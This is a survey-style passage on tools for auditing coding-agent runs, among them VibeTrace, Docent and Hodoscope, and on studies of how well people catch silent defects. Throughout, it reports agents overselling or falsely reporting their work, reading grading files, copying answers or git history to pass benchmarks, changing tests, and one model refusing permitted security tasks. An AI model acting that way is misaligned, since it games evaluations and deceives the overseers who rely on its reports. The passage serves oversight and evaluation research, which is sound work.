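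Records of agents' work often lack the evidence needed to check a claim. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. They also studied 395 claims that coding agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. For 56 of these, about one in seven, the records didn't show the state of the work clearly enough to determine what had been wrong with the claim, so a clearer display of the same records wouldn't have helped.

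Snapshots can also show which version of a program an agent tested. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, one agent reported that its finished program produced the required reports in two trial cases. But the final file differed from every version the agent had run. A commit after each tool call would let a reader compare the tested versions with the final one.

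AgentStepper's commits cover only the files in the agent's workspace. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) records activity at the operating system level, including every program the agent starts, file it opens and internet host it contacts. If an agent runs a script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them, the agent's trajectory may contain only the command that started the script, while AgentSpy would also record the files and the upload.

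On tasks that an agent had passed in all three runs, this record showed that the agent had read the benchmark's grading files in 7% of cases. Bühler and colleagues analysed the records with software, so their results don't measure how well people could use them. A list of every file opened could easily become clutter.

An independent record also has to cover the claim being checked. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. A commit would have shown the code change, but the program discarded all the commands for creating the tables because each block of them began with a comment. The user got the same errors as before. To check the agent's claim, someone had to look at the database or run the program.

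Even when the right evidence is available, someone has to recognise what it means. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system that holds an agent's changes for the user to approve or reject. The researchers tested it on routine commands with hidden destructive effects, such as deleting source files. In one test, the agent read two settings files that a command had altered and decided that the changes "appear to be expected validation fixes". The user could still reject the changes, but would first have to realise that the agent was wrong.

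## VibeTrace and other graph views of coding agents

AgentStepper lists a coding agent's messages in order, like a log. Several other viewers draw the run as a graph, with a node for each action and arrows from one action to the next. A graph takes up less space than the text and can show branches and repetition that a log reader would have to piece together. It can also hide the decisive detail behind a node that nobody opens, or become hard to follow itself. *From Watching to Steering* presented VibeTrace in November 2026. It is one of the few graph viewers that researchers have compared with an ordinary log.

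### From terminal log to branching graph

VibeTrace adds a graph to OpenCode, a coding agent that people can use in a terminal. It records 12 kinds of action, such as calling the language model, reading a file, running a shell command or starting a subagent (a second agent that takes over part of the task). Each subtask or subagent gets a card with its own small graph, which runs from the request to the outcome. Each node is an action, with an icon for its kind. Larger nodes are actions that took longer, and a node's opacity reflects how many tokens the action used. Failed actions are red.

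Hovering over a node shows the action's inputs and output, and clicking it opens the matching part of the conversation. Users can also filter the nodes to find steps that took a long time or used many tokens.

As in AGDebugger, a user can fork the run from an earlier point with a new instruction, and the old branch stays on the screen. One participant had the agent build a web page that suggested meals, but disliked the visual style, which the agent had chosen without asking him. He forked the run just before the agent started building, which kept the earlier discussion of features, and told it to settle the design first. On the new branch, the agent asked him about style, and he preferred the result. Forking saved him from starting again, but he hadn't needed a graph to find the problem, because it was visible on the finished page.

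### Three red nodes and one missing tool

Another participant asked the agent to compare two ways of adding interface elements to a chat application and to present the comparison as a web page. The agent started a subagent for each technique, and the graph split into two branches. Three nodes on the second branch were red:

1. A web search tool had refused a request because of a rate limit.
2. A shell command had failed because its list of arguments was too long.
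3. A call to the tool for writing files was invalid.

The first error was harmless because the searches after it worked. The other two happened because the agent had no write tool. It tried to save its notes by putting the entire text into a single shell command, which the system rejected. It then called the write tool anyway, and that failed too. The agent had finished its research but couldn't produce the web page. Giving it write access would fix both errors.

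The graph made the errors easy to find and let the participant check that the searches had continued. But he learned the common cause from the final node, which contained a written summary of the run and a suggested fix. If the agent wrote that summary, an ordinary log would have ended with the same text. In that case, the diagnosis also depended on an agent's account of its own work, which the 12 people the researchers interviewed before designing VibeTrace had doubted. The missing web page was an obvious sign of failure, so the case shows how someone might diagnose a known problem but doesn't show how they would discover a hidden one.

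### Ten questions about ten excerpts

The controlled test used ten excerpts from real coding sessions, each with one multiple-choice question about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents took the test online, each answering five questions with VibeTrace's graph and five with OpenCode's terminal log. The researchers made two versions of the questionnaire so that every excerpt appeared in both formats and an easy excerpt couldn't favour one of them.

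Participants answered 95% of questions correctly with the graph and 76% with the log (p < 0.01). They took 44.0 seconds per question with the graph and 99.7 with the log (p < 0.001).

The time saving was remarkably consistent. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each person's two results by size and adds up the ranks in each direction. With $n$ people, the test statistic is largest when everyone's difference goes the same way:

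$$z_{\max} = \frac{n(n+1)/4}{\sqrt{n(n+1)(2n+1)/24}} = \frac{105}{26.8} \approx 3.92 \quad \text{for } n = 20$$

The paper reports exactly 3.92 for time, so each of the 20 participants must have been faster on average with the graph. This is good evidence that the graph helps people answer specific questions about short stretches of a run.

### What a red node can't reveal

The test doesn't yet show that people can find unknown defects. The researchers had already done much of the searching by choosing the excerpts and writing the questions. Someone asked where an error occurred knows that there is one and that it lies within the excerpt. The answer options narrow the search further. A developer with a full run has none of this help. The test also didn't measure how often people would report an error in a run that had none.

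The graph also marks in red the errors that the software already recognises. For some questions, participants with the graph may only have had to look for a red node, while those with the log had to find the same failure in text. Colouring failures red in the log as well would show how much of the advantage came from the colour rather than the graph.

In the invented orders run, VibeTrace would draw the file tool's step as an ordinary node, with nothing in red, because the tool loaded only part of the data without an error. The row count would appear if someone hovered over the node, but nothing would prompt them to. Reading part of a file is quick, so the node would probably be small, and a filter for slow steps would hide it. The RepairAgent bug in the AgentStepper study would also look normal, because the failed tool call returned a success message.

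InconLens, by Yan and colleagues, compares repeated runs by the milestones they reached, which a language model proposes and a developer confirms. Links are green if runs reached the next milestone, orange if they recovered from a failure and red if they didn't recover. In the case study, agents had to rebalance an investment portfolio, and some got stuck repeating web searches without raising any error. Milestones could expose that failure, but only if they are defined correctly. The link to a milestone called "loaded the orders file", for example, would be green in the orders run.

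People using a branching view can also notice a failure that was not apparent from a summary. Suh and colleagues let six researchers use Atlas, their tree view of research runs, for about a week. One had understood from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This is a single report with no comparison group, but the researcher found the error without a study question pointing to it.

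### Usability and reusable skills

In a separate study, eight experienced users of coding agents did two tasks with VibeTrace, analysing returns in the film industry and building an application that turns a photo into a bead pattern. They gave it 85.9 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale. Scores averaged 89.4 on the eight statements about usability and 71.9 on the two about learning the system. Six of the eight spent most of their time in the graph panel, judging by cursor position. These results suggest that people would be willing to use VibeTrace. The study had no baseline and didn't score the defects participants found, so it can't show that VibeTrace helped them understand their runs better.

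The paper's benchmark measures the agent's performance. VibeTrace can turn a user's corrections into skills, which are written instructions for later tasks. After the fork in the meal project, for example, it saved a skill with the instruction to settle the design before building a page. The researchers tested such skills on 20 software repair tasks, with five attempts at each. Successes rose from 65 to 68 out of 100 attempts, while input tokens fell by 23% and cost by 15.5%.

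All the feedback in this experiment was automated. The benchmark's checker determined whether each practice attempt was right, and the researchers' software then sent the agent a standard message in place of a user's comment. The checker therefore made the judgement that people find hard when a defect is silent.

### A graph with the diagnosis attached

In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) tested a report that combines a graph of a failed coding run with a written diagnosis and suggested fixes. Ten developers and ten people in other jobs, such as design and product management, each reviewed three failures. They had only the raw log for one, the log and an explanation from a general chatbot for another, and Joshi's report for the third.

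| | Raw log | Log and chatbot explanation | Joshi's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause accuracy, developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Root-cause accuracy, others | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Minutes to understand, developers | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Minutes to understand, others | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

Eighteen of the 20 participants said without prompting that the diagrams were very helpful or essential. But the report also stated the root cause in words, so the study can't isolate the graph's effect. The chatbot's explanation, which had no graph, produced a large part of the improvement. In the Magentic-UI study, the Flowchart summary, which included no diagnosis, had the lowest accuracy of three designs on wrong outputs, although the questions differed.

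The scoring is also unclear. Each person saw one failure per condition, so marking ten people right or wrong could only give multiples of 10%. Figures such as 42% and 89% must involve partial credit, which the paper doesn't explain. The program that classified the failures was right in 26 of 32 cases, and the study doesn't report how people did when the program was wrong. Participants also knew that the runs had failed.

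### When the graph becomes clutter

*TraceView*, from June 2026, offers two graphs of a program-repair run. One has a single node for each step. The other splits every step into a thought, an action and a result, with up to five kinds of labelled link. One kind joins a thought to its action within the same step, and the other four join neighbouring steps. For a run of $n$ steps, this gives

$$\text{nodes} = 3n, \qquad \text{links} \le n + 4(n-1) = 5n - 4$$

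A 40-step run could therefore have 120 nodes and 196 labelled links in the detailed graph, compared with 40 nodes and 39 links in the simpler one. Users can filter the links by type.

The five researchers who tried TraceView gave it a median of 5 out of 5 for making runs easier to scan. Their ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5, with a median of 4. They had several complaints:

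- Nodes had names such as T0 and A0, which didn't indicate what the agent had thought or done. Participants wanted short summaries, or previews when they hovered over a node.
- Diagonal links were hard to interpret, especially when the preview of the linked text was empty.
- Labels such as "misalignment" weren't always clear from the graph alone.
- Short previews of actions left out needed context, while long ones were hard to scan.

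Some of these complaints are about clutter, but others are about too little information, as with a node called A0. Adding 120 summaries to the graph could make the links even harder to follow. Previews on hover might be a reasonable compromise, but the researchers hadn't yet tested them.

The labels also limit TraceView's use for finding new defects. A link is marked "misinterpretation" only after a person has read a tool result and the agent's next thought and decided that the agent misread the result, so the mark helps later readers find a fault that somebody has already noticed. Labelling is also slow. In an earlier project by Bouzenia and Pradel, the first round of labelling about 14,000 pairs from 120 runs took months. TraceView's survey did not test defect finding.

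Other projects ran into similar problems with dense displays. In the evaluation of *Graph of Trace*, an expert rated the largest graph, which had 23 nodes, 2 out of 5 for both interpretability and usability. The other six graphs scored 4 or 5 on both. Size can't fully explain the low scores, because one of those six had 21 nodes. Some graphs also had wrong links because, after a long run, the software sometimes attached a new branch to the end of the previous one. This made independent experiments look like a single sequence, and a reader could easily believe the graph was accurate.

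Yan and colleagues first used a single circular symbol to show each run's result at a milestone, including whether it was correct, how large the error was, how many rounds it took and what each agent had contributed. Experts found the symbols overwhelming, so the researchers replaced them with the coloured links and moved the detail to another panel. In the Atlas study, a visualisation researcher preferred a plain table to the graph because the table was easier to interpret.

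In *Graphectory Viewer*, merging repeated actions shrinks the graphs by only about 15% on average, so most of the reduction to about 35 nodes comes from hiding text. Merging can also hide a change in a command's result. In one example, a single node represents the same command at steps 0, 1 and 4, which the agent used first to investigate a bug and later to check the repair. A reader has to open the node and compare its tabs to see whether the result changed after the repair.

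*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied graphs of a language model's reasoning. Ten people who tried an early version complained about confusing lines and the effort of dragging a large graph around. One asked, "how did it generate so many nodes?" Another suggested three or four layers with three to five nodes each, or 9 to 20 nodes in all, well below the Graphectory average. Complaints about clutter don't necessarily mean that a graph makes people worse at catching errors.

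Wang and colleagues then simplified the graphs and tested them on 204 people. Half did verbal logic puzzles and half did visual ones, which involved completing a pattern of shapes. Each person saw the reasoning either as a graph or as organised text with the same content. Five of the 15 pieces of reasoning supported a wrong answer.

On the verbal puzzles, when the reasoning was faulty, people with the graph accepted its wrong answer 14 percentage points less often than people with text and reached the right answer 13 points more often. The benefit came from the hard questions. People with the graph were less satisfied, though, and found the task more demanding. On the visual puzzles, they corrected wrong answers 23 points less often than people with text but were more satisfied. The iGraph experiment on maths solutions also found an advantage for graphs over text, but these puzzles show that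 the advantage depends on the task. The researchers think the graph made logical steps easy to trace but did little to help people check the shapes. A graph of a coding run may have the same limitation when the evidence is in a chart or a screenshot.

### What the other viewers tested

*Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM viewer that shows each run as a sequence of thoughts, actions and tool results. Users can give positive or negative feedback on individual thoughts and actions. The paper reports no user study, so it provides no evidence on whether the viewer helps people find defects.

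*Graphectory Viewer* reports a small comparison of its graph with a command-line viewer, but the comparison didn't test whether people could find defects. Five people searched sets of 25 runs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times, a thought longer than 700 characters or a tool result longer than 20,000 characters. They succeeded in 2 of 25 attempts with the command-line viewer and 21 of 25 with the graph. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so practice may have improved their results with the graph.

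The tasks also suited the graph, which groups repeated commands into one node and shows the length of a thought by the size of an arrowhead. A short script could count repeated commands and measure the length of thoughts without either viewer. Neither repetition nor length is a defect in itself. An agent that runs the same command 20 times may be stuck or may be sensibly testing its code after every edit, and participants didn't have to decide which.

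The AgentGUI quiz didn't test defect finding either, though Zhao and colleagues had two runs that would have suited such a test. In both, the agent was improving a prompt for medical questions. In one, it copied answers to the practice questions into its final prompt, against its instructions, and the prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. In the other, the agent started to do the same but then rewrote the prompt without the copied answers.

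Asking people whether the result of each run was sound would have measured detection with the first run and false alarms with the second. Participants answered a few questions about debugging for each run, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone noticed the copied answers.

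## Docent and Hodoscope: finding defects across many trajectories

Docent and Hodoscope help auditors decide which runs to open, whereas nearly all the viewers so far start with a run that somebody has already chosen to read. An auditor who tests models on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring, may have thousands of runs and no reason to suspect any particular one. The scores are a poor guide, because an agent can pass by cheating or fail because the test is broken. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many defects that evaluators found only by looking inside runs. Some web agents had looked up the answers in an online copy of the benchmark. On τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, faulty and ambiguous tasks had led evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50% how often agents succeed five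 times in a row.

### From a question to a count

Transluce released Docent in March 2025. A user types a question, such as whether the agent ever did anything irrelevant to the task, and a language model searches every run for matches and writes a short description of each (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing Docent*). Other models sort these descriptions into groups, and the user can check them against the runs. Docent can also restart a run from a saved point with an edited message, much as AGDebugger does.

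Counting how often a behaviour occurs requires a stricter definition than a typed question provides. Transluce's documentation calls this definition a rubric. It is a written procedure that a language model applies to each run, and people can label runs by hand to improve it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, shows how much work a good rubric takes. One of its rubrics detects overselling, which means making work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The model has to collect the agent's claims, look for evidence of each in the record, and discard those with an honest caveat.

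The researchers tried their rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases flagged as severe, compared the results with a small set of hand labels, and rewrote the rubrics. They then used a second model to generate arguments against every severe flag. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset. Most of this checking was designed to remove false alarms, so the true rate could be higher.

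### Missing software in InterCode

InterCode is a benchmark of beginner-level security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Meng and colleagues first ran OpenAI's GPT-4o five times on each of 79 tasks, and it solved 68.6%. They then used Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck. Many runs had failed after the agent called programs that the test machine didn't have, so they used Docent to break down which programs these were. After they installed 14 software packages and gave the agent internet access, the solve rate rose to 78%.

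If these rates count all 395 runs, the agent succeeded about 37 more times. That difference is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Unlike a list of suspicious runs, this result shows that the test environment had real defects and that repairing them raised the agent's success rate.

However, it doesn't show how much each repair contributed. In its short announcement, Transluce credits only the packages, although internet access changed at the same time. At least one task needed a download, so internet access was a proper repair for that task. But an agent with internet access may also find published solutions. Kirgis and colleagues mention security agents that found flags in blogs. Meng and colleagues cite an online solution to one InterCode task, but don't report checking whether any of the new successes came from such a source.

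Eleven tasks still failed on all five attempts. The researchers worked through these by hand and found that four were broken:

- One had a wrong official answer because of a missing escape character.
- One had an outdated answer because an internet address had changed owner.
- Two required the agent to look at an image, which the setup didn't allow.

The agent solved five of the other seven tasks with hints or edits to its code. One hint pointed it to a file named "hidden". Solving a task with such help shows how close the agent was to succeeding, but not that the task was defective.

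Researchers searching for unintended shortcuts in Cybench, a harder security benchmark, found a task whose setup file contained the flag. An agent had solved the task by reading the file. When the researchers removed the flag from what the agent saw, the agent failed all ten new attempts, which is good evidence that its earlier success depended on the leak.

Meng and colleagues say that Docent's summaries often contain false alarms, and they propose a benchmark to measure how many of its findings are right and how many defects it misses. Their successful repairs are strong evidence that the defects they confirmed are real, but can't be used to estimate either number.

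### Checking the analysis as well as the runs

By 2026, people were asking coding agents to analyse collections of runs. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that these agents may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or choose examples that support a misleading story. The final report may show none of this. To check it, a person has to read the coding agent's own log, where the important choices are hard to find among hundreds of lines.

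An analysis plan breaks the work into steps that a person can inspect. A query step filters, groups or combines data and shows the query and the resulting table. A reading step sends data from that table to a language model with a fixed prompt, and the model's claims link to the evidence. In Transluce's demonstration, a query selected 200 successful runs on SWE-rebench, a software repair benchmark, and a reading step scored each for possible cheating. Transluce found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes.

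The plan makes some silent defects easier to see. If an analysing agent loaded only the first 1,000 rows of a table, the limit would appear in a short query instead of deep in a log. The demonstration covers only 200 runs and excludes every failed one. A reader can see this but still has to judge whether it affects the conclusion.

A plan may also run before anyone reads it. Transluce's documentation, *Analysis Plans*, says users can have reading steps approved automatically. Transluce reports no test of whether people catch more mistakes with a plan than with the analysing agent's ordinary log.

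### Hodoscope and the unasked question

A rubric can cover only the behaviour its author has in mind. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a run on SWE-bench, another software repair benchmark, in which the agent found the official repair by looking through the project's history with `git log`. The researchers showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". The model recognised the problem after they explained the trick. This is a single case, but it shows why an auditor might want a tool that doesn't need a description of the defect in advance.

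Hodoscope compares groups of runs, such as runs by different models on the same benchmark. It works in three steps:

1. A language model summarises what each action did and why, leaving out names of files and projects. Reading lines from a source file gets almost the same summary in any project.
2. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and software uses these to place the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
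3. Hodoscope calculates where one group's actions are more concentrated than those of the others.

For group $g$ at point $p$ on the map, the difference is

$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \ne g} f_{g'}(p)$$

where $f_g(p)$ is the density of the group's actions at that point and $K$ is the number of groups. If one model has a density of 0.6 somewhere and two others have 0.1 and 0.3, the difference is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The map shows positive differences in red. A person clicks on points in the red areas, reads the original actions and decides whether they are cheating or just a different way of working.

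This led to a new discovery in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from real projects and asks agents to write it again. One red area for the model MiniMax-M2.5 contained commands for reading a project's history. The benchmark's creators had left the history in place, so the agent could find the original code and copy it. The maintainers removed the history and tested the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and its runs took almost four times as long.

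Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. The paper's scores are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the test had only 16 tasks. In that case, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from eight solved tasks to three, and the others lost two tasks each. A two-task loss could easily be chance for any one model. The paper gives no before-and-after scores for unaffected models, which would have shown how much scores normally change between tests. The loophole was real, since the researchers could read the copying in the runs, but its effect on the other four scores is less certain.

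Hodoscope also recovered two known kinds of cheating. One was the use of project history on SWE-bench. The other was on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by changing the tests. Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like.

### How much reading Hodoscope saves

Besides the map, Hodoscope can produce a ranked list of actions to read. The ranking favours actions from the red areas but also draws from across the map. Zhong and colleagues measured how far down the list the first clear case of cheating appeared, and compared this with its position when the actions were in random order.

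| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions counted as cheating | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Position of first case, random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Position using density within one group only | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Position with the full Hodoscope ranking | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The paper describes this as a 6- to 23-fold reduction in reviewing effort. The size of the saving depends heavily on how rare the cheating is. If $M$ of $N$ actions count as cheating, a person reading in random order reaches the first one, on average, at position

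$$\frac{N+1}{M+1}$$

ImpossibleBench has 297 cases among 26,375 actions, so someone reading in random order would reach a case after about 89 actions, close to the measured 91. On Commit0, they would reach one after about six, so the ranking saves them from reading only five actions.

Hodoscope's main idea, comparing groups, clearly helped only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, a ranking based only on where one group's actions were concentrated did about as well.

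The researchers used fixed rules, not human reviewers, to decide which actions in these lists counted. On SWE-bench, any use of `git log` or `git show` was enough. The measured saving therefore assumes that a reviewer recognises the problem immediately, but Claude Opus 4.6 failed to do so with an action of this kind. Both orders also had an advantage because they started in the group known to contain the cheating. An auditor with 15 models on Commit0 wouldn't know which list to read first. If they read the top action for each model in random order, they would reach MiniMax-M2.5 eighth on average.

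Some defects are unlikely to stand out on the map. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Hodoscope works less well when every group behaves the same way, or when a behaviour occurs in only a few runs. The summaries can also hide defects, because the model that writes them is prompted to leave out the contents of successful output. In the invented orders run, this would remove the row count, so loading part of the file would look the same as loading all of it.

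Once a person has found a new kind of cheating, examples of it can make an automatic search better or worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples to the instructions of models that judged ImpossibleBench runs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36% to 44%, but the stronger GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have narrowed the stronger model's attention.

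### Refusals in 6,390 security runs

Auditors can also find serious defects with much simpler tools. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied 6,390 runs in which nine models each attempted 71 security tasks ten times. Its researchers first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noticed that some models refused the work, while others gave up partway and asked the user for help.

They then used ordinary programs to measure the length and contents of all the runs and search for specific phrases. About 30% of the runs by one model, which they call B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In these runs, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually entered into the tool for submitting answers. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 runs. Its score had made these refusals look like failed attempts to solve the puzzles.

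A language model also labelled individual messages in a small subset of the runs, looking for statements such as a claim that the task was impossible. Scanning ten failed runs from each model cost about £30 per statement. The researchers checked some positive and negative labels by hand, but say a statistical check would have been better.

The evidence for B4's refusals doesn't depend on those labels, since the repeated message is plain in the record. But UK AISI did not fix the refusals and rerun the tasks, as Transluce did with InterCode, so the effect of the refusals on B4's score is unknown.

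### Estimating what a search missed

The guide by Dubois and colleagues sets out a procedure for this kind of work. The auditor defines a question, organises and reads some of the runs, makes the question more precise, then builds, tests and applies an automatic scanner. The examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source library that UK AISI developed with Meridian Labs.

In the guide's main example, researchers reading low-scoring security runs noticed refusals. They searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but the search missed refusals that were worded differently. They then built a language-model scanner with four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. In a test on 400 samples labelled by one researcher, the scanner assigned the right category 99% of the time.

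That is an excellent result, but refusals are easier to recognise than most silent defects. The researchers also changed a definition after seeing the test results and retested the scanner on the same labels, so the second test was not independent. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of the field's knowledge comes from informal experiments.

Their advice to check runs that the scanner didn't flag is particularly useful, because checking only the flagged runs reveals false alarms but not missed defects. NIST, the US standards agency, had a person confirm every case of successful cheating it reported from its own benchmark runs, but warned that its tool might have missed others.

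A random sample of unflagged runs can put a limit on the number missed. If a person reads $n$ of them and finds no defects, the highest defect rate $r$ that is still reasonably likely, at 95% confidence, comes from

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose a search flags 200 of 10,000 runs and every flag is right. Someone reads 300 of the other 9,800 and finds no defects. Up to 1% of the unflagged runs, or 98 runs, could be faulty, so the search may have found as few as 67% of the faulty runs. To show that it found at least 90%, the person would have to read about 1,300 unflagged runs without finding a defect. Even this assumes that readers recognise every defect they see, and the studies of single runs give little reason to expect that.

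How much effort to spend on this depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when an auditor is looking for something rare and serious, such as an agent deleting a database, a person can easily check the few flagged cases. The auditor should therefore try to miss as few cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

### Discoveries without a comparison group

No controlled user study of Docent or Hodoscope appears to have been published. Meng and colleagues report none, and Zhong and colleagues reviewed their cases themselves. They found each problem in under ten minutes after opening at most 12 actions, but they had built Hodoscope and knew well how agents cheat. Someone new to the work might miss the problems when looking at the same actions.

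The discoveries still have an advantage over many laboratory results. In the AgentStepper study, the researchers already knew the bugs and told participants that each run had one. Zhong and colleagues found the loophole in Commit0 without being told about it, and the maintainers later confirmed it by repairing the benchmark. But searches that find something are more likely to lead to a paper, so a list of discoveries can't show how often a tool succeeds.

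It also can't show whether the interactive display helped. Hodoscope's measured saving comes from its ranked list, which an auditor could read in a spreadsheet, so it isn't evidence that the map helps. Docent's search results could also appear in a plain table. A fair test would give three groups of auditors the same large collection of runs, whose defects other experts had already established. One group would have ordinary search and simple charts, another would have the automatic results as a plain list, and the third would have the full viewer. The first group would need charts because a graph of run lengths was enough to draw attention to B4.
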